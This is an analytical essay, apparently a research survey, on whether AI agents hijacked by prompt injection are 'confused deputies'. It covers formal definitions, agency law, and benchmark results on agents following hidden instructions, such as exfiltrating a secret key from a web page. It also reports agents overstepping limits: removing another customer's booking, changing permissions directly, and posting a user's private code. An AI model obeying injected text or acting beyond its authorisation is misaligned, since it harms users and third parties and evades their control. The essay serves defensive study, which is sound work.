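If the assistant saves its summary in Ana's notes, everyone who wrote to her has influenced a file that none of them may write to, so even an honest summary needs an endorsement. It seems fair to treat Ana's request for a summary as that endorsement, though not as an endorsement of forwarding anything. The programmer of a conventional program can put summarizing and forwarding in separate steps, but an agent does both in the same loop. If Ana's request endorses the whole loop, case 1 is no longer an attack. The definition takes the endorsements as given, so we can't use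 it to determine how far hers extends.

The result also depends on the order of the steps, which looks like an accident of the definition. If the assistant first saves an endorsed summary and then forwards the contract, the endorsed step separates the forwarding from Mallory's slot. The part after the endorsed step contains no attacker, so it passes the test trivially. If the assistant forwards the contract first, the same two acts fail.

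### Explicit and implicit designation

Rajani and colleagues distinguish attacks by where the deputy gets its reference to the location. They use the term "explicit designation" for cases like the compiler example, in which the customer supplies a reference to the billing file instead of the output file.

In what the paper calls a "value attack", a trusted step in the program copies the contents of location $r'$ into location $r$. The attacker may write to $r'$ but not to $r$, so the attacker puts 42 in $r'$ and the deputy copies it to $r$. The paper calls this implicit designation because the deputy already has the reference to $r$ and the attacker influences only what the deputy writes there. It compares the attack to SQL injection, in which an attacker targets a database through a web form and the web server is the deputy.

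Implicit designation can also happen without copying. For example, the deputy reads a true-or-false value that the attacker set, then writes 41 to a protected location if the value is true and 42 if it is false. Both numbers come from the deputy's own code, but the attacker decides which one the deputy writes.

An injected email usually works by implicit designation. Ana's assistant could already write to her outgoing mail before Mallory's message arrived, and the message influenced what it wrote there. An email can also combine explicit and implicit designation. If Mallory writes "replace the text of file 8812 with the following paragraph", she identifies the file explicitly, but she also supplies its new contents and causes an edit that would not otherwise have happened. In case 1 she does point to the contract, but the assistant only reads it, and the model does not cover reads.

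*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes a realistic counterpart to the value attack. An agent is allowed to change the bank account where a merchant receives its money, and hostile text leads it to enter the attacker's account. The account number is in the right format, so it passes a format check. The attacker needs to choose only the value entered, not the tool or the merchant's record.

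### What stops these attacks in the model

Rajani and colleagues then ask which mechanisms make a program free of attacks. In their capability system, no step can obtain a write reference that it may not use. A customer therefore cannot pass the compiler a reference to the billing file, so an attack by explicit designation fails.

Attacks that rely on implicit designation still work under capabilities, because the trusted step did not get its reference from the attacker. The paper proves that capabilities stop every attack if neither the unendorsed trusted steps nor the starting memory contains a write reference to a protected location that the attacker wants to change. Rajani and colleagues call these restrictions "extremely strong" and say they leave the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Under them, Ana's assistant could not send mail or change anything else worth attacking.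 The result formally supports what Leslie said on the mailing list about a program that keeps its own table of capabilities.

Their alternative is provenance tracking. The system gives each value a label no more trusted than any principal who influenced the value. Before an unendorsed step writes to a protected location, the system checks the labels and refuses if anyone without permission for that location influenced the write. The paper describes two versions.

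The lower-overhead version tracks values as the program reads and copies them, but not what influences which step runs next. It stops the value attack but would miss the example with 41 and 42. The paper proves it sufficient only under restrictions, though these are weaker than the ones capabilities need. Mallory could exploit the same gap in a conventional mail program by writing "send the contract to everyone Ana has emailed this year". The contract and the addresses are all Ana's data, so no value in the outgoing messages would carry Mallory's label, even though the messages would be sent only because of her.

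Full provenance tracking also labels the choice of what to run, so if a program does something only because of a value the attacker set, everything it writes as a result counts as influenced by the attacker. Rajani and colleagues prove that this stops all confused deputy attacks in any program written in their language. It would also stop Ana's assistant from forwarding the contract after an endorsed summary, because Mallory's label stays on her email.

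Full tracking also stops harmless programs. Rajani and colleagues compare ten short examples, five with an attack and five without. Plain access control lets all ten run. Full tracking stops all five attacks, but it also stops two of the harmless programs, neither of which has a slot for an attacker.

Full tracking would probably be much more restrictive with a language model. The model chooses each action based on the whole conversation, so once the conversation includes Mallory's email, her label belongs on everything the model does afterwards. Applied strictly, full tracking would stop the assistant from sending any email after it read a message from outside, unless Ana endorsed each email it sent. Agent systems that track provenance can be less restrictive if they keep outside text away from the part that plans the actions.

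### A definition based on the user's permissions

Siu and colleagues, writing in March 2026, start from what the user may do. They represent permissions as a set $R$ of pairs, where $(s_1, s_2) \in R$ means that $s_1$ may access or influence $s_2$. A confused deputy arises when

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$$

Here $s_{user}$ is the authenticated user who started the task. The paper's example is much like case 2. An agent has permission to read the HR database for administrative work, and it becomes a confused deputy if it looks up all employee salaries for a user who lacks that permission.

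They treat indirect prompt injection as a separate violation, with two conditions of its own:

$$\exists s \in \mathcal{L}(x):\; s \notin S_{auth} \quad \text{and} \quad H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 0$$

The input $x$ is the text that functioned as an instruction, $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the set of sources it came from, and $S_{auth}$ is the set of authenticated sources. $H_a$ is 1 if the action $a_t$ serves the user's objective $o_0$, given what has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. In their example, an agent summarising customer emails finds an instruction in one of them to send all customer data to an attacker's address. Nobody has authenticated the sender, and sending out the data does not help with the summary. They require both conditions, an unauthenticated source and an action that does not serve the objective, so that useful outside instructions, like the recipe's oven temperature, do not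 count as attacks.

Under these definitions, Case 1 is an indirect prompt injection, not a confused deputy attack, because Ana started the task and is allowed to read the contract and send it to anyone. Siu and colleagues still classify the forwarding as a security breach, so they disagree with Rajani and colleagues about what kind of breach it is.

They describe $\mathcal{L}$ and $H_a$ as oracles, functions that specify what one would need to know but not how to find it out. They use another oracle, $I$, to identify which input caused an action. They call identifying that input an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

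### Does their formula catch the salary case?

Siu and colleagues also give a single formula for whether an action is secure. The user's objective must be permissible, the agent's conduct so far must serve it, and the action itself must serve it, so that $H_a = 1$. The formula also includes two conditions that they call source authorisation and data isolation.

They write that the salary case violates source authorisation. Their formula does not support this. For every source of an instruction, the source condition is

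$$s \in S_{auth} \;\lor\; H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 1$$

The employee has logged in properly, so $s$ is in $S_{auth}$ and the condition holds. It would hold even without the login, because fetching the salaries serves the objective the employee set.

As written, the source condition can never be the only condition that fails, because the formula also requires $H_a = 1$, and the source condition is true whenever $H_a = 1$. The same problem affects another example from Siu and colleagues, in which a recipe website tells a cooking agent which payment card to use. They call this a breach of source authorisation even though the purchase serves the user's task, but under the formula, serving the task is enough to satisfy the condition.

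Data isolation can catch the salary case. It requires that whenever information goes from a source to a destination, the pair of them be in $R$. There are two points at which the salary case might violate this:

1. The agent sends a query to the HR database. If the query counts as the employee's information, the pair of employee and database is missing from $R$ and the action is insecure. But the framework attributes text that the agent generates to the agent, which may use the database.
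2. The agent sends the salaries to the employee. This is insecure if $R$ lacks the pair of database and employee. $R$ is directional, so barring the employee from the database is not enough, and whoever sets the permissions must also leave out the reverse pair.

One could reasonably classify the salary case as a failure of data isolation, since somebody saw data they were not allowed to see. Case 1 would then look much more like the salary case, because the assistant sends Ana's information to Mallory when it forwards the contract, and $R$ presumably does not allow that either.

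### Who counts as the requester

The condition that Siu and colleagues give for a confused deputy names the user. Suppose we replace the user with whoever directed the act:

$$(s_{director}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$$

Their own oracles would identify the director. $I$ finds the text that functioned as the instruction, and $\mathcal{L}$ finds its source. In case 1, the text is Mallory's email and the source is Mallory. She isn't allowed to access the contract but the assistant is, so case 1 now meets the condition. In case 2, the employee both started the task and directed the act, so the verdict doesn't change.

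This substitution is an inference from Siu and colleagues' definition, and they do not make it themselves. It suggests that the dispute over case 1 is about who counts as the requester. People on either side can agree about every permission in the case and still disagree about whether to call the agent a confused deputy.

The altered condition is too broad because it also covers case 3, where Ben directed the assistant to a contract he could not access. Requiring that the action not serve the user's task would exclude case 3, but it would also exclude case 2, since showing the salaries is what the employee asked for. A condition based on endorsement works better. If someone who has the permission endorses an instruction, we can treat the instruction as that person's own. Ana endorsed Ben's request, but nobody entitled to see the salaries endorsed the employee's.

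Some writers on agents already treat the attacker as the requester. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the "effective initiator" of an indirect injection is the attacker, while the authority is the user's. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, defines a confused deputy as an agent that injected content manipulates into using its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. It adds, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." This definition doesn't compare permissions.

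Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a definition whose result depends on who $U$ is. There is a confused deputy if a user $U$ lacks a privilege, a deputy $D$ has it, $U$ sends $D$ a request, and $D$ uses the privilege as a consequence. Gallo calls $U$ the user, but the definition doesn't require $U$ to have logged in or started the task. Case 1 meets all four conditions if $U$ is Mallory, but fails the first if $U$ is Ana, because she has the privilege.

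The same paper also offers a way to include case 1 while keeping Ana as the requester. In Gallo's model, a request carries only the privileges its author selects for it, which may be far fewer than the author has. For example, someone may ask an agent to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions to delete files. If the request carried only permission to summarise, the deletion is invalid, even if that person could have deleted the files. Forwarding the contract is likewise invalid if Ana selected only the privileges within the scope of her task, but valid if she selected all the permissions she delegated, because the token she gave the assistant covers sending any mail.

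Gallo concedes that an agent under an attacker's influence might present an act as its own initiative, outside the chain that began with the user's request. Gallo (2026) writes in a September sequel, *Beyond Proof of Possession*, that to exclude this, every action must pass through the check and the system must be able to tell which request caused it. Siu and colleagues also rely on knowing what caused an action.

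*Silent Egress*, from February 2026, also accepts the label "confused deputy". It says that the ambiguity concerns the principal's intent, which would mean that Ana's assistant knows it works for her and misjudges what she wants. But the paper's reason is that an agent cannot reliably distinguish a user's request from instructions in the page it fetched. That sounds like a failure to tell who is speaking, which again raises the question of who made the request. The remark about intent fits case 4 better, where no outsider gave an instruction and the assistant misjudged what Ana wanted.

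### Verdicts on the five cases

The table compares the two formal definitions with Hardy's and Karp's tests. Under Hardy's test, a program is a confused deputy if it has authority from two sources. Under Karp's, it is one if it used its permissions on something another party designated. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a mailing-list thread that Miller started in March, Jonathan Shapiro called Karp's wording a useful starting point. He added that the deputy also has no way to connect the resource with the specific permission it means to use. Ana's assistant in case 1 has only one credential, so this addition would count against calling it a confused deputy.

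Surprisingly, the assistant in Case 4 fails under Rajani and colleagues' definition. Nobody told it to forward anything, but a different message would have led to a different result, and the definition ignores whether the message's writer wanted that result. Treating the writer as an attacker may seem unfair. If we instead treat the message as part of the starting memory, there is no attacker and the assistant passes.

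In Case 5, Siu and colleagues' symbolic definition of a confused deputy doesn't match their description of it in words. If Ana isn't allowed to read the customer records, the assistant is a confused deputy under the symbolic definition, because she started the task and lacks a permission that the assistant has. Their description also says that the command came from an authenticated source, but here it came from Mallory. They say that their framework covers one agent working for one user and doesn't fully address agents with several principals, which may explain the mismatch.

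| Case | Hardy's test | Karp's test | Rajani and colleagues | Siu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mallory's email gets the contract forwarded | No. The assistant has only Ana's token. | Yes. Mallory picked out the contract. | Yes. Mallory changed what left Ana's account and could not have sent it herself. | No. Ana may send her own contract, so this is an indirect prompt injection. |
| 2. An employee asks for salaries | Only if the employee's own login counts as a second source. | Yes. The employee picked out the salaries. | Not covered, because the assistant only reads them. Changing a salary would count. | Yes. The employee may not read the salaries and the assistant may. |
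| 3. Ana endorses Ben's request | No. The assistant has only Ana's token. | Yes, taken literally. Ben picked out the contract. | No. Ana endorsed the step that sends it. | No. Ana may send the contract, and doing so serves her task. |
| 4. The assistant acts on a hint | No. The assistant has only Ana's token. | No. Nobody picked out the contract. | Yes, if the message's writer counts as an attacker, because other text would have changed what was sent. | No. Ana may send the contract, but sending it does not serve her task. |
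| 5. Mallory's email reaches the company database | Yes. The assistant has credentials from Ana and from the company. | Yes. Mallory picked out the records. | Not covered while the assistant only reads the records. Mailing them from Ana's account would count. | By the symbols, yes if Ana may not read the records. By the description, no, because Mallory gave the command. |

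## How the case differs from ordinary delegation

People routinely use someone else's permissions at a third person's request. For example, a lawyer phones an office for a contract, and the secretary sends it from the employer's account. The lawyer had no access to the account and chose which document to send, yet nobody would call the secretary a confused deputy. The employer may not have chosen to send that contract, but had hired the secretary to deal with callers like the lawyer. In case 1, Ana gave her assistant the power to send mail, but she neither chose to send the contract nor authorised Mallory to choose for her.

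*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the problem with two graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. In case 1, the delegation graph is in order because Ana gave her assistant its authority. Mallory appears only in the provenance graph, as the source of an email. The review argues that every tool call should be checked against both graphs, to establish what authority is available and whether the content behind the call is entitled to invoke it. But the lawyer would appear in the secretary's provenance graph too, so an outsider's presence there doesn't show that anything is wrong unless one also knows what the principal allowed.

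### Ability, permission and task

Permission systems often merge an agent's delegated permissions, its task scope, and its ability. An agent's ability covers every operation that would succeed if the agent attempted it. Forwarding the contract was within the assistant's ability and delegated permissions, but outside its task scope.

An agent can also fulfil its user's request by doing something the user has no permission to do. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* describes a man who used Anthropic's Claude, through agent software called OpenClaw, to book a class and then asked it to move him up the waitlist. It did so by removing another customer. The agent was evidently able to change a stranger's booking, but the man had no permission to do that and so could not pass any on to the agent.

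Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, gives an invented example in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. An employee named Emily asks an assistant to get her access to a dashboard. Her sign-in establishes who she is and her request shows what she wants, but neither determines what the assistant may do for her. Vuppala warns against solving this by giving the assistant a shared administrator account, which would let it do far more than Emily's task requires.

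Companies have long tolerated employees having more permissions than they need. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Teams Can Manage Agentic AI Risks*, companies commonly copy an existing set of permissions to a new employee's account instead of working out the minimum. The article argues that this was manageable because people understand context and fear consequences, while agents do neither. The claim about agents is too strong, since models often ignore an instruction that is out of place, but the contrast explains why an access token with broad permissions seemed harmless when a person held it.

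Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, points out that people express what they want as a task, but software sets permissions for single operations, and the harm appears only in the outcome. A user might approve forty-seven operations one by one without ever being asked about their combined result. Asking Ana to approve each tool call would therefore not guarantee that she had approved what the calls achieved together.

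### Power and authority in agency law

The law of agency covers people who act on behalf of others (their principals), and it separates what an agent can bring about from what the agent is entitled to do. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) comes from a summary of case law that American lawyers often consult. Under its rules, an agent has actual authority if the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. An agent has apparent authority, a "power" to affect the principal's legal position, when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent is authorised and that belief is based on something the principal communicated.

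Suppose a shop owner privately tells the manager never to place an order above $1,000. The manager places one for $5,000 anyway, and a supplier who doesn't know about the limit accepts it. The manager had no actual authority to place the order, but the owner may still have to pay.

Ana's token gives her assistant a comparable power over her mail, but the legal rule doesn't apply. The mail server has no beliefs about what Ana wants, and Mallory could hardly claim she reasonably believed that Ana wanted her to have the contract.

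An agent's actual authority extends beyond explicit instructions. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, reproduces the Restatement's rule that this authority includes acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares this implied authority to the way AI developers handle incomplete instructions. In its example, a principal allows up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. An agent who picks a $95 courier over a $75 postal service with recent delays has probably acted within that authority. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded it and may owe the principal the extra $50.

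One exercise in the casebook is quite close to case 1. Paul hires Adam to sign contracts for first editions of some gaming books. The seller, an old enemy of Paul's from school, slips in a clause sending any claim over the bullying Paul suffered there to private arbitration. Adam is able to sign the agreement, and Paul hired him to sign agreements. But no reasonable person would think that a request to buy books included giving up the right to a trial over something unrelated, so Adam has no authority to sign and the contract doesn't bind Paul. The seller chose the term, as Mallory chose the contract, and put it in a document that the agent had good reason to handle.

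Under the Restatement, an agent also may not use the principal's property or pass on the principal's confidential information for a third party's purposes unless the principal consents. A human secretary who forwarded the contract because Mallory said to would have breached this duty, even if the secretary had full use of Ana's mail account.

### Where the legal comparison stops

Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook that a computer program "cannot be an agent" in law, even when it serves as an intermediary. The legal relationship requires the agent's consent, and Riedl and Desai note that software does not agree to work under anyone's control. It also does not face the financial and criminal penalties that help keep human agents within their authority. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports further difficulties that the legal scholar Noam Kolt identified, including how to determine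 what an AI agent knows or should know, and how much discretion the principal's words gave it.

The law's test also serves a different purpose. Suppose Ana tells a human secretary to send the contract to the other side's lawyer on request, and Mallory convincingly poses as that lawyer. The secretary may well have had actual authority, because any sensible person would have believed that Ana wanted the contract sent. It's reasonable for the law to protect a blameless agent. But a security engineer wants to know whether Mallory got something she wasn't entitled to, and she did, however reasonable the secretary's belief was. Agency law therefore supports distinguishing the assistant's power from its authority, but it can't settle whether case 1 involves a confused deputy.

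### Requests an agent should sometimes follow

In case 3, Ana authorises the act by telling the assistant to do what Ben asks, and the assistant's evidence of this is her instruction in her own part of the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a document on how the company's models should behave, gives quoted text, attachments and tool outputs no authority by default, but allows someone with authority to explicitly delegate some to them in an instruction.

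The delegation can be partial. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant to adapt its style to a customer's saved preferences but to ignore anything in them that would affect the substance of its replies. The preferences include instructions to end every reply with a thank-you and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. In the correct reply, the assistant includes the thank-you and refuses free shipping.

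Ana's instruction has limits too, though she hasn't stated them. Suppose Ben's email asks for the contract and, much further down, for the minutes of a board meeting. "Do what he asks" literally covers both, but if Ana read only the top of the email, she endorsed only the first request. The same issue arises in Siu and colleagues' example of a recipe website that names a payment card. Someone who says "follow this recipe" accepts the website's oven temperature, but hardly its choice of payment card.

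A request in a shared channel is harder to judge. Suppose Ana's assistant reads a work channel in which a coworker, Priya, asks it to send her the contract. Priya's login is good evidence of who she is, but the act is authorised only if Ana has also allowed Priya to direct the assistant. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent must follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal". By adding the assistant to the channel, Ana may have designated everyone in it, or she may only have wanted it to take notes.

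Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave makes someone's status as a user depend on their role in the conversation, so a coworker who types requests to the assistant might qualify. Anthropic also acknowledges that roles can be ambiguous. Even if Priya is a legitimate user, she isn't entitled to everything Ana's token can reach. If she asks for a document she isn't allowed to open, the situation is like case 2, with Ana in the company's place.

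An agent often ought to give a booking site the user's passport number when asked, even though the site is an outside party. If Ana has asked for an international flight and the airline needs her passport number to book it, her request authorises the disclosure, just as the delivery job authorised buying gasoline. The agent uses the site's form only to learn what the booking requires, so Ana doesn't have to let the site direct the agent. A fraudulent site could show the same form, so the agent also needs evidence that it is on the right site and that a trip like this one requires a passport.

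Requests can also come from another agent. Say the assistant has a sub-agent read Ana's mail, and the sub-agent reports that the contract should go to Mallory. Under Anthropic's guidance, a main agent's instructions to its sub-agents count as a principal's instructions, but what the sub-agents send back is only information. The report is therefore decent evidence that somebody asked for the contract, but not that Ana wants to send it.

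This rule gives less protection in the other direction. If Mallory's email has misled the main assistant, and the assistant orders a sub-agent to send the contract, the order comes from the sub-agent's proper principal. The sub-agent can follow the rule and still do what Mallory wanted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the term "confused deputy" to cases where an agent that lacks a permission asks an agent that has it to act, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. It adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

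The sub-agent's act would be authorised if it could be traced back to a request from Ana that covers it. Siu and colleagues leave open how authorisation should carry over when one agent hands another a subtask. *Delegation Without Trust* requires that each step's authority be cryptographically traceable to a human grant. Such a record would prove that the permission came from Ana, but this is not enough, because the permission also came from her in case 1. The sub-agent would also need evidence of what Ana asked for, such as her original request in her own words.

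### The advance-consent argument

So far Ana has asked for something fairly definite. Suppose she instead tells her assistant, "Deal with my inbox." Many of her emails are requests, and dealing with them means doing much of what people ask, such as moving a meeting or resending an invoice. Arguably, Ana has endorsed her correspondents' requests in advance. Mallory's email would then have the same standing as Ben's, and case 1 would become case 3.

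The argument has some force. Implied authority exists because principals can't list every act in advance, and an assistant that asked Ana about each email would not be handling her inbox for her. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise says that models working as agents should fill in the details of incomplete instructions, while carefully controlling side effects.

The best reply is that Ana has agreed to let her assistant consider what people write to her, but not to let it do whatever they say. A secretary who finds a demand for payment in the post checks whether the employer owes the money. The demand is a reason to investigate, and perhaps to pay, but the decision depends on the employer's interests. Anthropic likewise asks Claude to treat instructions in a shared email as information and to decide what to do based on its principals' guidance.

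It can be hard to tell from a single act which of these happened, because an assistant that considers Ben's request and agrees to it sends the same email as one that simply obeys him. Telling them apart requires varying the request and the sender. An assistant acting on Ana's behalf would send a meeting agenda to a colleague but not a contract to a stranger, while an obedient one would send both.

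Agency law limits advance consent too. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duties, but the consent must cover either a specific act or a specified type of act that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. The agent must also disclose the facts that matter to the principal's decision. "Deal with my inbox" might specify routine correspondence, but it would be very odd to read it as also specifying the disclosure of confidential contracts to strangers.

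OpenAI's rule looks stricter because it requires explicit delegation. But the same document tells models to follow the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, so it's unclear how much a broad instruction delegates. The advance-consent argument seems right about requests that Ana would expect her assistant to handle and wrong about Mallory's.

### What users expect

We can establish by conceptual analysis that Ana's token doesn't show she wanted the contract sent, and that Mallory can't acquire authority just by writing an email. Which acts "deal with my inbox" covers depends on what people expect when they give such an instruction, so we can't determine that by conceptual analysis.

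Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* describes a case from September 2026 in which Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard belonging to the tech reviewer Matt Robb and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb had chosen "Always" when asked to allow the action, but thought Muse would still ask him before accepting an offer. Meta maintained that the agent had respected its privacy controls, and promised to make the prompt clearer. Both accounts can be true, but if we treat the setting as Robb's advance consent, we hold him to something he didn't know he had agreed to.

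*How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* (Help Net Security, 2025) describes a user study in which participants used a simulated assistant that asked to share their data for various tasks. About 95% allowed automatic sharing at least once, and about 90% shared information that the task didn't need in at least some scenarios. Yet they withheld Social Security numbers almost half the time, even in tasks that required one. The permissions people grant are therefore a poor guide to what their tasks need, since they can be too broad or too narrow.

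The answers also varied with the type of task. Around 56% of participants chose to always share data for entertainment tasks, but only 22% did for financial ones. In travel tasks, people would let the assistant look up the weather but resisted when it tried to retrieve passport scans from their cloud storage. This complicates the passport case, because an act can be necessary for a booking and still surprise the person who asked for it. That person might feel differently about an airline's form that asks only for the passport number. The study is only indirect evidence about Ana's inbox, because it dealt with sharing data, not with agents that act on an outsider's request.

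### Misdirection and overreach

In case 4, Ana asked for a summary, and the assistant forwarded the contract because an email mentioned a deadline. No outsider asked for anything. In Biometric Update, Vuppala describes a similar real test, which he says "wasn't an attack." His team had built a workplace assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant tried to change the permissions directly instead of filing the required request.

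This is overreach, in which an agent goes beyond its task on its own initiative. It differs from misdirection, in which an outside party gets the agent to serve that party's purpose. A confused deputy requires misdirection even on the broad reading, and nobody tried to misdirect the agent in case 4 or in Vuppala's test.

Small changes to the facts can change whether the assistant is a confused deputy. The tester had only mentioned the problem, but in Vuppala's invented version, Emily tells the assistant that the owner is out and asks, "Can you just give me access?" If the assistant had an administrator's credential and used it for her, she would have obtained something she wasn't allowed to grant herself, and the assistant would be a confused deputy even on the narrow reading.

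Overreach is common and has several names. Riedl and Desai call it the "errant tool problem" and give the example of a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. Siu and colleagues call it "capability misuse" when a cooking assistant asked to suggest recipes looks through the user's medical records for dietary restrictions. The assistant has permission to read the records and reads them to help the user. They list capability misuse separately from confused deputy attacks.

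The distinction between misdirection and overreach matters because an attacker can direct an agent to the most valuable document and keep trying until the attack works, while nobody is steering an agent that overreaches. The remedies may also differ, because a model could learn never to go beyond what it takes to be its task and still be wrong about who set that task.

Whether the result is misdirection or overreach depends on what the sender was trying to do, not on whether the email contains an instruction. Suppose Mallory, posing as the other side's lawyer, writes only that the deal will collapse if she doesn't have the contract by Friday. If the assistant sends it to her, Mallory has brought about the act just as deliberately as in case 1. But an honest lawyer might have written exactly the same sentence, so the assistant cannot tell from the text what the sender intends.

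The assistant doesn't need to know this to act correctly, because forwarding the contract goes beyond summarizing, no matter who wrote the email. Vuppala similarly wants the permission system to refuse an agent's direct change to permissions, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning prompted it. His system can do this because the agent has no right to change permissions, whereas Ana's assistant has the right to send mail on her behalf.

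## Experiments on whose requests agents carry out

An email's text may not show whether an outsider misdirected the agent or the agent overreached on its own. An experimenter can tell more easily, because they write every message, know what each one is for, and can repeat the task without the outsider's text. If the agent takes the action only when the text is there, the outsider directed the action. If the agent takes the action either way, it overreached, and the result isn't evidence about confused deputies.

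### Agents that follow a stranger's text

Most of these experiments use a design that became standard with AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. The agent works in a simulated bank, mailbox or calendar, and the user gives it a legitimate task. The experimenter hides an attacker's instruction in a tool's output. Two separate checks then record whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

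*Silent Egress* used a simple version of this design. The agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and could make web requests. The experimenters put a secret key in its context and asked it to summarise a web page. The software automatically fetched the page, including its title and description, and this material contained a hidden instruction to send the key to the attacker's server. The attack counted as successful if at least one request reached that server, which happened in 423 of 480 runs (88%). It never happened in 120 runs with harmless pages, so the agent was acting on the hidden instruction.

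The agent's reply looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks, so the user would usually have noticed nothing. Attacks that asked for the whole key at once worked in 238 of 240 runs, while attacks that asked the agent to send it in four pieces worked in 185 of 240. Sending the key in pieces was harder, so the difference probably comes from mistakes by a small model rather than refusals based on who was asking.

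The set-up favoured the attacker because the key was in plain view and the developer's instructions to the model covered only how to use the tool. The 88% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a real product. A smaller test, with 30 runs per defence, is more informative. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web pages lowered the rate from 100% to 67%, and marking the page as untrusted data made no difference. A list of approved web addresses stopped every leak, but the agent still tried to contact the attacker's server in all 30 runs.

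### Rates for frontier models

The leading developers' models follow hidden instructions much less often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results that OpenAI published in August 2026. Averaged over OpenAI's test environments, indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against Sol in about 0.05% of attempts.

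A direct attacker is somewhat like the employee in case 2, and an indirect attacker is like Mallory. On these figures, Sol resisted attacks from its own user far better than attacks from an outsider. But the attacks in the two tests may have differed in difficulty, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to who was asking.

In Anthropic's tests, attackers' success rates depended heavily on the agent's safeguards and environment. According to VentureBeat, tests that Anthropic published in May 2026 found that attackers hijacked a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts with its safeguards off and 0.5% with them on. VentureBeat also reports that an attack on the older Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker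 succeeded at least once within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases.

The last two numbers don't fit the idea that every attempt has the same independent chance of working. If it did, the attacker would almost certainly succeed within 20 attempts:

$$1 - (1 - 0.178)^{20} \approx 0.98$$

Nearly all attacks must therefore have failed in some scenarios, while in others they succeeded within a few attempts. The success rate over many attempts matters more to Ana than the rate for a single attempt, because Mallory can keep sending emails.

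Tests from outside the companies are harder to find. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Since these tests, Anthropic has published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, and OpenAI has released GPT-6. Current rates may be lower, although *INFUSE* found that newer models were not consistently more robust.

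### Comparing outsiders with ordinary pressure

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, cover both misdirection and overreach in one benchmark. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user asked, and expanded them into 286 tasks. For each task, they listed in advance the actions the user had not authorised, but left the agent technically able to take them. In one task, the user asks why some code won't compile and tells the agent to consult a forum. The agent posts the user's private code in a reply on the forum, then reports the correct fix.

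The experiment covered 6,864 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks. Another model judged whether the agent took at least one of the listed actions in each run, and it agreed with a human on 97 of 100 sampled runs. Agents took such an action in 19.2% of runs. The rate was 19.1% among runs in which the agent completed the task, so users can't infer from a finished task that the agent stayed within its limits. More reasoning effort didn't change the overall rate.

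The 19.2% mixes two kinds of failure, so it is not a rate of confused deputies. In 118 tasks, the agent came across malicious text meant to misdirect it. In the other 168, the pressure was benign, such as a vague instruction or a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden one. *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should ask before acting, describes all of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark as a measure of overreach, which is true if overreach means any unauthorised act, including one induced by malicious text.

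Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the type of pressure. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 17.6% of runs with malicious text and 23.5% with benign pressure, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). This is imperfect evidence that agents overreach more readily than they obey strangers.

The benign category includes situations where someone without authority argues that an act outside the task is reasonable or urgent. These situations fit the broad reading even though that person isn't an attacker. Every task also contains some pressure, so we can't tell how many of the unauthorised acts in the malicious runs would have happened without it.

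The benchmark also let agents consult a simulated user, who refused any proposal outside the task. Agents that asked before finishing exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking before acting gives the principal a chance to endorse or refuse the act, but in 214 of the 313 runs that contained both a question and an unauthorised act, the agent asked only after it had acted.

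### Permission to act on someone else's work

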